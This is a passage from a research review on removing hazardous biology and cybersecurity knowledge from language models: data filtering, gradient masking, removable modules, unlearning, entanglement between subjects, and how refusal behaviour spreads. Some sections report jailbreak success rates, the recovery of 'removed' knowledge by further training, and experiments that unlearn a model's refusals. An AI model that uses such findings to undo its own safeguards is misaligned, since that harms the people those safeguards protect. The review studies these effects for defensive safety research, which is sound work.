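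Rathi and Radford express the effect on medicine as a compute slowdown. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These ratios look dramatic because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise loss by about 56%, and a 30-fold slowdown would raise it by about 19%.

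The slowdown grew with model size, but it depended on accurate labels. When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold could compensate in larger models, but they then learned everything else somewhat less well.

### Reserving part of each layer

If labels are unreliable, a developer can keep all the texts and control where in the network the model learns from them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with a method called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, to a small part of the network. In every layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (the units that make up the attention part) and 64 of the 4,096 MLP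 neurons. Training then treated three groups of articles differently:

1. On articles labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn from it. The method sets the gradients of all other weights to zero.
2. On a random 10% of the other articles, the method switches the reserved weights off. The rest of the network has to make the prediction alone, and only the rest learns.
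3. On the remaining 90% of the other articles, training is normal. All weights take part and all can learn.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero, which removes what those weights had learned. Without the second rule, the rest of the network could come to rely on the reserved weights for ordinary text, and removing them would damage the model's performance everywhere.

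The third group contains unlabelled biology, such as a description of a bacterium in an article about medicine. Normal training could store this knowledge in any of the model's weights. But the reserved weights have already specialised in biology, so these passages should mostly change those weights, which should reinforce the separation.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. With the reserved weights turned off, the model did about as well on Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so only about 0.7% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest had just 64 million weights. But the two languages share little vocabulary, so they are probably easier to separate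 than biology and medicine.

For the Wikipedia model, the researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict filter also removed those labelled as medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The researchers also used these three additional subjects to test adjacent knowledge.

The weak filter provides almost the simplest form of the control. The model trained with it predicted adjacent articles less well than the unfiltered model did, even though the filter had removed none of those articles and no one had changed the model's weights after training. It had also trained for the same number of steps, so more of its training was on the adjacent subjects. Biology articles evidently help a model learn medicine, chemistry and environmental science, so a model trained without them does somewhat worse in those subjects.

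SGTM removed more biology than either filter. Its loss on adjacent articles fell between theirs and was higher than the weak filter's, although both models had trained on those articles. Shilov and colleagues attribute this gap to biology within the adjacent articles, which SGTM had moved into the reserved weights and then removed. If so, the method worked as intended. But the reserved weights could also have held concepts that medicine itself requires, or the restrictions could have made training less efficient in general.

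SGTM made training somewhat less efficient. On general subjects such as history and culture, the SGTM model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% less compute (the paper also says 6%). Both filtered models did better on these subjects than the unfiltered one, because training that would have gone to biology went to other articles. But at any given level of general or adjacent knowledge, SGTM left less biology knowledge in the model than filtering did.

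The models' knowledge of biology was also hard to restore. The researchers trained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the original unfiltered model.

| Method | Training steps to restore biology | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
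| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

RMU's quick recovery suggests that RMU had hidden most of the biology. By this test, the SGTM model resembled one that had never learned the biology. All of these results concern how well small models predict text, because the models were too weak for a test like WMDP. Researchers can also use SGTM to vary how much two subjects share weights, and therefore how entangled they are.

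### Modules for several kinds of knowledge

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds neurons to every MLP layer and divides them into modules, one for each kind of hazardous knowledge. On virology text, the model predicts using both its general weights and the virology module, but training updates the module more often than the general weights, which are sometimes frozen entirely. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it. Deleting a module after training removes what it learned.

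The main test used a model with 800 million weights. Its training data contained 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each subject's module can be on or off, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 configurations. A developer who relied on filtering would have to train 16 models to get the same range.

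Roland and colleagues measured knowledge with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts a given kind of text as well as a normal model did halfway through its training. Averaged over five configurations, deleting modules removed knowledge nearly as well as filtering did, and performance on general text stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. The removal also withstood further training on the deleted subject about as well as filtering did. With the unlearning method MaxEnt, the knowledge came back almost completely.

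Filtering lost its advantage when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. It had to treat the unlabelled half as harmless, while GRAM let all its modules learn from that half and isolated the four subjects much better. With all four modules switched on, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone. But with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable changes to a filtered model, combining the changes for all four subjects made the model worse at everything.

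The researchers repeated the basic comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM matched filtering at every size. With the module removed, larger models still predicted virology text better than smaller ones did, but they fell further behind a normal model of the same size.

These results are strong evidence that training can keep the effects of hazardous text from spreading across a network, but weaker evidence that it can separate hazardous knowledge from closely related knowledge. The four subjects are far apart, and the comparison was with general text and the other three subjects, so it does not show how much ordinary biology a model loses when the virology module is removed. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, also warns that some dual-use capabilities may be "so entangled with general knowledge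 that no method can separate them cleanly". It adds that the tests measured how well the models predict text, which may differ from how well they perform real tasks.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Filtering, SGTM and GRAM all require training a model from the beginning, so they can't be used on models that already exist. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes REX, which tries to gather a trained model's hazardous knowledge into removable parts. It works on mixture-of-experts models, where researchers can add or delete individual MLP blocks (the experts).

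REX first finds the eight experts in each layer that the model uses most for hazardous text relative to general text. It adds a copy of each and weakens the originals. Training on hazardous text then updates only the copies, while training on general text switches the copies off and updates only the original experts. Extra loss terms train the model to send hazardous text to the copies. Finally, REX deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

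The table compares the original models with the results. Adjacent subjects are the ten MMLU subjects in biology and health or the four in computer science, depending on the target.

| Model and target | WMDP (%) | Adjacent subjects (%) | Other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 → 32.4 | 86.9 → 66.9 | 81.7 → 79.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 → 29.6 | 88.7 → 68.2 | 84.4 → 83.2 |
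| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 → 33.6 | 81.5 → 59.8 | 73.1 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3.5, computer security | 57.6 → 28.2 | 81.8 → 58.5 | 82.5 → 81.4 |
| Intern-S2, computer security | 58.9 → 26.3 | 87.4 → 72.1 | 85.0 → 84.4 |
| Gemma 4, computer security | 50.8 → 29.4 | 69.7 → 47.3 | 74.5 → 72.7 |

Adjacent subjects lost 15 to 23 points, while the others lost less than 3. REX therefore separated hazardous knowledge from general knowledge much better than from knowledge of adjacent subjects.

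Deletion alone also left much of the hazardous knowledge in place, because that knowledge had stayed outside the removable experts. After deletion but before the round of RMU, the three models still scored 63% to 70% on WMDP's biology questions. But the choice of experts mattered. In Intern-S2, deleting the copies left the score at 64%, compared with about 79% after deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts.

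Without REX, the same light RMU did far less damage to adjacent knowledge, apparently because it removed little knowledge of any kind. In Intern-S2, it lowered the WMDP biology score to 33.3%, almost as far as REX did, but left the score on adjacent subjects at 85.8%, only 2.9 points below the original. Jin and colleagues then trained both the RMU and REX models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material taken out. The RMU model's WMDP score returned to 81.0%, while the REX model's rose to 55.0%.

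Real removal may not require losing about 20 points in adjacent subjects. The biology forget set consists of research papers full of ordinary biology, and REX directs the learning from all of it into the experts it will delete. Weakening the original experts may do further damage. Comparison with a version of Intern-S2 trained from scratch without those papers would show how much of the loss comes from the data, but no such model exists.

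Some of the loss may have been avoidable. After REX had removed computer security from Qwen3.5, later training on ordinary instructions raised the model's score in adjacent subjects from 58.5% to 65.3%, while its WMDP score stayed near guessing (28.2% before and 27.3% after). Some knowledge of computer science evidently returned without the hazardous part, though the exact gain is uncertain because the adjacent test has only a few hundred questions. In biology, however, adjacent and hazardous knowledge rose together in all three models.

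### Why filtering barely weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a form of filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed the model's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities rising steadily during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

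Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code that the model chooses. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered version solved 81.0%. The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

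The score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next with the security material, and it still rose by 48 points without it, so the filter prevented only about a sixth of the gain. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which may matter to an attacker who needs many exploits to work. But the filtered model was still good at hacking, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored about as well as guessing on some tests of hazardous biology.

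One explanation is that the ability to write exploits comes mostly from general skill. Writing an exploit requires reading code carefully, debugging, planning and using software tools, all of which a model also learns from harmless programming tasks. The test supplies the source code and a hint, so the model needs to recall fewer facts, much like the filtered biology models when they were given the abstract. If this is right, hacking and programming depend on many of the same mechanisms, and no filter could remove one and fully preserve the other.

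The other explanation is that the filtering was incomplete. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, and Moonshot removed material only from later stages of training. The base model would then have kept any security knowledge it had already learned. Tests of K3 by British and American government institutes suggest that it had learned a good deal. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The best American models averaged 28.5. The filter may also have missed security lessons in ordinary code, such as a bug fix with a comment explaining how an attacker could have used the bug. Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that even a few such errors can weaken a filter considerably.

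Leftover knowledge in the base model can't explain the result alone, since K3 presumably had the same knowledge and scored 33%. Later training raised the score to 81%, through either general practice or security material that the filter had missed. General practice seems the more likely main cause, because Moonshot greatly expanded reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task while removing the security tasks. General practice would also have made the leftover knowledge more useful, since better programming skills would let the model apply more of what the base already knew about security.

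This result is compatible with the success of GRAM, which measured how well a model predicts text about cybersecurity, because a model can predict such text poorly and still find a flaw in a program it is given. The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* may likewise come more from the difference between recalling facts and carrying out a task than from any difference between biology and computer security.

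Varying the strictness of the filter would help to distinguish between the explanations. If missed material is responsible, a stricter filter should keep lowering the hacking score while leaving ordinary programming mostly intact. If general skill is responsible, the hacking score should level off and fall further only when programming falls too. A test of factual security knowledge would also help, because if the filter worked, the model should do much worse on questions about known attack techniques, even if it still wrote exploits almost as successfully. The cleanest experiment would also train the base model without security material, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, but that would be extremely expensive at the scale of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

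## Does damage fall when only the entanglement is reduced?

If unlearning one subject damages another because the two share machinery, the damage should be smaller in a model where they share less. In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues published what they describe as the first direct test of this prediction.

### Why the earlier evidence was indirect

Earlier studies, such as those by Maini et al. and Shah et al., compared different facts, forget sets or methods within the same model. But the facts that seemed more entangled also differed in other ways, such as their wording or how often they appeared in the source texts.

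Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured entanglement inside the model before unlearning began. They worked with image classifiers and represented each image by φ, the vector that the network computes just before its final layer. For a forget set F and a retain set R, their entanglement score is

ES = [(1/|R|) Σ ‖φ_i − μ_R‖² + (1/|F|) Σ ‖φ_j − μ_F‖²] / [½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²)]

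The first sum runs over the retain images and the second over the forget images. μ_R and μ_F are the means of the two sets, and μ is the mean of all the images. The score is high when each set is widely spread and the two means are close together. For example, suppose φ is a single number, with retain images at 4 and 6 and forget images at 0 and 2. The score is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. If the forget images move to 3 and 5, the score rises to (1 + 1) / 0.25 = 8.

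Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by their distance from μ and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the low, medium and high sets had average scores of 310, 1,077 and 1,612. The researchers then compared each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. They took the difference in accuracy (d) on the forget, retain and test images and combined the three into one measure:

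ToW = (1 − d_forget)(1 − d_retain)(1 − d_test)

Differences of 10, 5 and 2 percentage points give 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84, and a perfect match gives 1. Every unlearning method did worse on highly entangled sets than on less entangled ones. The drop was largest for methods that train the model to give forgotten images wrong labels. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such training also makes the model more likely to mislabel similar retained images.

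However, the study used different images for each level of entanglement, and other properties of the images matter too. For example, most methods had more trouble with images that the model had memorised more strongly. Comparing unlearning methods has a similar weakness, because a method that does less damage may also remove less knowledge.

### Six models with different amounts of entanglement

To vary the model instead, Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM, a training method that confines what a model learns from labelled biology articles to a few reserved weights. They trained six models with 254 million weights on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps and ordinary training before that. Shilov and colleagues had deleted the reserved weights after training, but Wybitul and colleagues kept them, so all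 six models retained their biology knowledge. They did not give the unlearning methods the locations of the reserved weights.

The researchers then checked whether SGTM had separated biology from the other subjects. They sampled 1,024 test texts for each pair of subject groups, averaged the model's final-layer vectors over each text and scaled the results to length one. They compared the two groups with three measures:

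1. The entanglement score from Zhao and colleagues.
2. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares similarity within the groups with similarity between them. If two texts from the same group have an average similarity of 0.8 and two from different groups have 0.5, it is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6.
3. The sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both groups onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points on each line would have to move to turn one group into the other.

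All three showed biology moving away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, Wybitul and colleagues compared adjacent articles (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) with the remaining non-biology articles. SGTM had treated these two groups alike, but they also moved apart, by only a quarter to a third as much. The researchers suspect that unlabelled biology in the adjacent articles caused this.

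The training schedule may explain why the last 20% or 40% of steps had so little effect. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, fell along a cosine curve after a short warm-up. If it fell to zero, the last 20% of steps made up less than 2% of the total step size, the last 40% about 12%, and the last 60% about 35%.

Each of the six models then went through three unlearning methods. Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA) is a form of gradient difference. With the same notation as before, it minimises

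L_WGA = L(S_R, w) − λ·L_α(S_F, w)

L_α is the usual loss with each token's contribution multiplied by p^α, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. With α = 0.1, as in this experiment, a token with p = 0.9 keeps 99% of its weight and one with p = 0.001 keeps 50%. Unlearning therefore focuses more on tokens the model still predicts well.

Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR) does not train on biology texts at all. It trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights w₀:

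L_WDR = L(S_R, w) − λ·√(average of (w_i − w₀,i)² over all weights)

The retain texts continually repair the damage to other subjects, but nothing repairs the damage to biology. The remaining method, RMU, pushes activations on biology text towards a random point and holds them steady on retain text. Here it acted on layer 7 of 16 and changed MLP weights in layers 5 to 7.

Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings of each method, with five runs per setting, and compared the models at the point where biology loss had risen by 0.4. None of the methods trained on adjacent articles. The table compares the most disentangled models, trained with SGTM for at least 60% of steps, with the model trained without it.

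| Method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times less | About 4 times less |
| WDR | About 1.3 times less, but standard errors overlap | Same order of models, but standard errors overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times less, but the 20% model breaks the order | No clear order |

### What else changed with the entanglement?

The WGA result is the strongest evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage. The texts and the algorithm stayed the same, so neither can explain the difference between the models. The damage also followed the measured separation. Models trained with SGTM for up to 40% of steps formed one group and those with 60% or more formed another, and the separation had also jumped between 40% and 60%.

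The other two methods, RMU and WDR, provide weaker evidence. Under RMU, the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the most disentangled models, although it was trained almost identically to the model without SGTM. The researchers trained only one model at each level, and repeating the unlearning runs does not show how much identically trained models would differ. The losses on retained text were also about a hundred times smaller under RMU than under WDR, so small differences between models could produce a large ratio. Under WDR, the models ranked as expected, but the gap was small enough to be noise.

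Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may change more than entanglement. For example, it makes training slightly less efficient, though such a small loss seems unlikely to cause a fourfold difference in damage.

A more serious possibility is that SGTM makes biology easier to destroy, because knowledge that depends on a few reserved weights may be fragile. Unlearning could then raise the biology loss by 0.4 with a smaller change to the model, which would do less harm elsewhere even if the overlap between subjects had stayed the same. A test would be to train a model that learns biology in the same few weights but also uses them heavily for everything else. If unlearning did as little damage to that model, then concentrating biology in a few weights would matter more for limiting damage than separating it from other subjects.

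The experiment's results could also occur if the method hid the biology knowledge instead of removing it. A method that blocks access to biology has to distinguish it from other text, which is easier when the two produce clearly different activations. Training the model further on a little biology would help show whether the knowledge was still in the weights.

The choice of method affected the damage much more than the choice of model. Entanglement changed the damage by a factor of four at most, while the damage from RMU and WDR differed by a factor of about a hundred. Some of that gap may reflect how much each method hides, but imprecise methods could still cause much of the damage. The models were also small, and the researchers measured only how well the models predict text. In large models with ordinary training, natural differences in entanglement may be smaller than those SGTM produced.

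### Does knowing a fact's location help?

Entanglement is different from location. Two subjects can share weights even if nobody knows which ones, and many other facts may be stored in the same place as a fact whose location is known. Much work on editing and unlearning assumes that one should first find the weights that store a fact and then change them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption for editing.

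They applied causal tracing to 652 facts that GPT-J could recall, to estimate how much each layer contributed to recalling each fact. They then edited the facts at different layers and measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.91, for example, the score is 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9.

Causal tracing did not predict ROME's success. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Little variation was left to explain, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. This means that an edit can override a fact from almost anywhere in the network.

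With ROME, the edited layer explained 1.1% of the variation in damage to neighbouring facts, and adding the tracing result raised this to 1.5%. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing and strengthening facts, Hase and colleagues found that tracing never explained more than an additional 2% of the variation in damage. The layer where causal tracing places a fact therefore does not determine which edits harm neighbouring facts.

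Causal tracing may be bad at finding where a model stores facts. A successful edit does not show that causal tracing found the right place, because edits can work in many places. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) optimized edits to make a model more truthful. Edits to 16 randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as edits to the 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness.

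To avoid this problem, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, decided in advance where a model would store the facts. They first trained all of the model's weights on the invented TOFU authors it would retain. They then trained only a random 10% of the value vectors in its MLP layers on the authors it would later have to forget. For unlearning, they allowed changes either to those vectors or to another random 10% elsewhere. The table gives the area under the curve of forgetting against retention, where higher is better.

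| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, correct vectors | Llama 3.1 8B, other vectors | OLMo 2 7B, correct vectors | OLMo 2 7B, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The correct vectors gave the better result in four of eight comparisons, as expected by chance, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues also trained the chosen vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts. The other vectors did this about as well as the correct ones.

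Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and taught their personal details to OLMo models with one and seven billion weights. Training on texts about a group could change only the random 5% of eligible weights assigned to that group. The people to forget came from three groups and the people to retain came from the other three, so the two sets of details were stored in different weights.

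None of the standard unlearning methods accurately targeted the weights that held the details to be forgotten. The best of them on email addresses, SimNPO, had an AUC of 0.515, which means that a random weight holding those details looked more altered than a random other weight only 51.5% of the time. The researchers then ran gradient difference but let it change only the correct weights. This made the smaller model forget email addresses about as well as SimNPO did, and the model retained the other details well. After further fine-tuning on other people's details, fewer of the forgotten addresses came back than with any other method, although SimNPO was just as good at preventing numerical details, such as phone numbers, from coming back.

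The disagreement may come from where the two experiments stored the knowledge to be retained. Lee and colleagues had trained all the weights on the retained authors, so the correct vectors and the other vectors probably both held some of what the model should keep. In LACUNA, the correct weights held none of the personal details to be retained, so restricting changes to those weights protected these details directly. The benefit may therefore have come more from storing the retained details in separate weights than from locating the details to be removed.

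LACUNA also lacks the comparison that Lee and colleagues made. Boglioni and colleagues did not run gradient difference on a random set of weights of the same size, so some of the benefit could come from changing fewer weights. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the facts came back after further training. Location may matter little for the immediate trade-off but more for lasting removal.

The choice of which weights to change can matter even when where a fact is stored is a poor guide to that choice. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, taught a model facts through known sets of weights and scored each unlearning run as forgetting minus collateral damage. A measure that located the storage site almost perfectly (AUC 0.981) identified the better place to unlearn for only 17 of 36 facts. Changing one particular set, a LoRA module, worked better for 35 of the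 36.

Their alternative ranks groups of weights by the predicted effects of the planned update. It uses gradients to estimate how much changing each group would help forgetting, subtracts the larger of two kinds of predicted damage, and favours groups with little effect on neutral text. On LACUNA, it gave better average results than the methods they compared it with in all six tests using NPO and SimNPO. It selects weights where the target and the retained knowledge conflict least, which is closer to measuring entanglement than to locating a fact.

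Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, disagree with the negative results on location. They report that editing and unlearning work very differently depending on how one chooses the components to change. Their result is compatible with the findings of Qian and colleagues, since some components can be better places to intervene even if the model does not store the fact there.

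### Random changes of the same size

Damage could also come from the size of a change. To check, one can measure how much an edit or unlearning run changed the weights, make a random change of the same size to a fresh copy of the model, and compare the damage. If random changes harm the same knowledge just as much, that knowledge is fragile, and losing it is not evidence that it overlaps with the target.

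*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) includes this control for editing. It compared three editing methods with random low-rank noise in the same layers, matching the size of the change in each layer, and also tested the noise at five strengths. When general ability was similar, all three editors harmed the model's ability to weigh evidence more than the noise did. Noise that cut the MMLU score to 37% harmed this ability less than MEMIT did, even though MEMIT left the score at 60.5%.

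The size of the edits therefore can't explain all the damage. But weighing evidence is a general skill, so the result does not show that edits spread to particular facts through shared weights. The control also fails when the edit is extreme. In a Mistral model, one fine-tuning method changed the weights so much that both the edited model and its randomly altered counterpart broke down.

Some random changes are much more harmful than others of the same size. A weight matrix strengthens inputs much more along some directions than others. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) divided these directions into ten groups, from strongest to weakest, and applied random changes of the same total size to each group. Changes to the strongest directions harmed general abilities the most. An edit could therefore do more harm than noise just because it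 changes directions that all kinds of text use, even if the edited fact has no special link to what the model lost.

A stricter control would keep the directions that an edit responds to and change only what it writes. The study of evidence-weighing tried something similar by training each edited fact towards another fact's new answer, but at 1,000 edits these mismatched answers destroyed the model and made the comparison useless. All of these controls concern editing, and unlearning seems to have no published equivalent.

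### Is the damage mutual?

Another control removes two subjects in turn, each from a fresh copy of the same model. If unlearning biology harms chemistry because they share machinery, unlearning chemistry should also harm biology. The two losses need not be equal, however. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the model's loss on subjects A and B. As in the GradSim calculation, a small step that unlearns either subject changes the other's loss in proportion to g_A·g_B. But for each unit of forgetting, the damage is

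(g_A·g_B) / ‖g_A‖² when A is the target, and (g_A·g_B) / ‖g_B‖² when B is the target.

Suppose g_A has length 2, g_B has length 1 and their dot product is 1. Unlearning A until its loss rises by 0.4 then raises B's loss by 0.1, whereas unlearning B by the same amount raises A's loss by 0.4. The damage is four times as large in one direction, even though the overlap is the same. Unequal damage is therefore compatible with shared machinery, but simple overlap would hardly explain large damage in one direction and none in the other. In that case, one subject might depend on the other, as physics depends on mathematics.

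Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, come closest to running this control. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject groups and built ten forget sets of 50 passages from each group. They unlearned each set separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested the resulting models on all ten groups. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original level on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages from the same group and 2.4 times on other groups.

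Su and colleagues report results for every pair of target and tested subject. Unlearning some subjects caused more damage elsewhere, and some subjects were more easily damaged when others were unlearned. Su and colleagues describe these differences but do not check whether the damage is mutual by comparing the effect of unlearning subject A on subject B with the effect of unlearning B on A. Such a comparison should also adjust for how much the model forgot each target. Their damage ratio does this by dividing the rise in log perplexity on the tested texts by the rise on the forget set. Using the average figures, log perplexity rose about 54% as much on unrelated groups as on the target.

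Mutual damage would not prove shared machinery either, because similarity between texts is also mutual. Su and colleagues trained a model to predict the damage ratio from features of the texts, such as their length, vocabulary and similarity in meaning. For gradient ascent on Llama, this predictor explained about 82% of the variation when tested on subjects left out of its training. Similar texts may also share machinery, so the result is consistent with both text similarity and shared machinery as explanations.

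Studies in other settings that tested both directions have found clear asymmetries. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) unlearned facts in one language at a time. Unlearning in Farsi noticeably affected answers in Arabic, but unlearning in Arabic had only a marginal effect on Farsi. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, training a model on question answering after mathematics made its mathematics worse, but training in the opposite order left question answering largely stable. The paper attributes this to how strongly each update moves the weights in directions that the other skill is sensitive to.

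The six Wikipedia models would allow a more direct test. Wybitul and colleagues unlearned only biology, but someone could unlearn another subject, such as geography, from the same models. If SGTM reduced the sharing between biology and everything else, unlearning geography should damage biology least in the models trained with the most SGTM.

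## Do dispositions share mechanisms with knowledge and with one another?

The damage described so far has been to facts and skills. An edit or unlearning run may also change a model's dispositions, its tendencies to act in certain ways across situations, such as refusing harmful requests or flattering users. If dispositions share mechanisms with one another, a model that stops refusing requests about hacking should also refuse fewer requests about other harms. If they share mechanisms with specific knowledge, changing one fact could make a model less fair in general. If they share mechanisms with general capability, a large change in a disposition should also affect how well the model does ordinary tasks.

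### Harmful answers outside the forget set

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, tested whether unlearning some harmful answers would suppress others too. From 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, they randomly chose 100 for the forget set and kept the other 100 out of training. For each request in the forget set, an uncensored model wrote a harmful answer and GPT-4o wrote a refusal. The retain set was a thousand ordinary conversations.

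They compared unlearning with plain refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse but doesn't train it against the harmful answers. The unlearning methods included RMU, circuit breaking and Safe Unlearning, which combines NPO with refusal training. The table shows how often ten hand-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) produced an unsafe answer. The last column is the models' perplexity on harmful answers to the held-out requests.

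| Model | Training | Requests in the forget set (%) | Held-out requests (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary conversations only | 73.2 | 74.2 | 1.8 |
| | Refusal training | 23.2 | 27.3 | 2.0 |
| | RMU | 9.7 | 14.6 | 4,580 |
| | Circuit breaking | 5.3 | 7.4 | 21,500 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 1.5 | 1.7 | 763,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary conversations only | 65.4 | 67.8 | 1.7 |
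| | Refusal training | 56.0 | 54.3 | 1.7 |
| | RMU | 0.1 | 0.5 | 33,700 |
| | Circuit breaking | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1,760,000 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 0.1 | 0.8 | 589,000 |

The unlearning methods protected the models almost as well on held-out requests as on those in the forget set. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to similarities among harmful answers. In the original models, the activations for harmful answers form a cluster separate from those for harmless ones. Plans for different crimes also share steps, such as using a false ID, and open with the same phrases, such as "Here's a plan". After Safe Unlearning, Llama hardly ever opened an answer to a harmful request that way. But when it was asked about business etiquette in Japan, the probability that it began with "Here" only fell from 0.934 to 0.928.

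The perplexities suggest that the model learned to avoid a kind of answer, though Zhang and colleagues describe this as implicitly unlearning other harmful knowledge. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and this version of Mistral has about 33,000. A model with no knowledge, even of English, that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary. Safe Unlearning raised both models' perplexities on harmful answers far above that level. Both gave these answers less probability than a model with no knowledge would, so they must still have been able to distinguish them from ordinary text. In one held-out answer, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004, though the model can hardly have forgotten the word.

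The spread therefore seems to involve a disposition more than knowledge, but it has limits. In another test, of 240 requests in 16 risk categories, the protection often failed where the harm was subtle, as in discrimination, or depended on context, as with a chemical sprayer that could have an innocent use. The model apparently did not acquire a general aversion to harm. The protection may have spread to answers with a similar form, since a single uncensored model wrote all the harmful answers in the forget set and probably gave them a common style. A forget set with harmful answers by several writers, in several formats, would help separate the effect of style from that of harmfulness.

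### Refusals that decline together

The loss of refusals can also spread to other domains. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, made two models unlearn their refusals in one domain, either cybersecurity or a broader category called safety, and then measured refusals in seven domains. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused before and after unlearning.

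| Domain tested | Mistral, cybersecurity target | Mistral, safety target | Qwen, cybersecurity target | Qwen, safety target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 → 6.0 | 67.0 → 10.0 | 93.0 → 10.0 | 93.0 → 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 → 64.0 | 94.0 → 36.6 | 98.0 → 91.0 | 98.0 → 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 → 94.5 | 96.5 → 39.5 | 100 → 94.5 | 100 → 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 → 99.0 | 100 → 96.5 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 71.0 |
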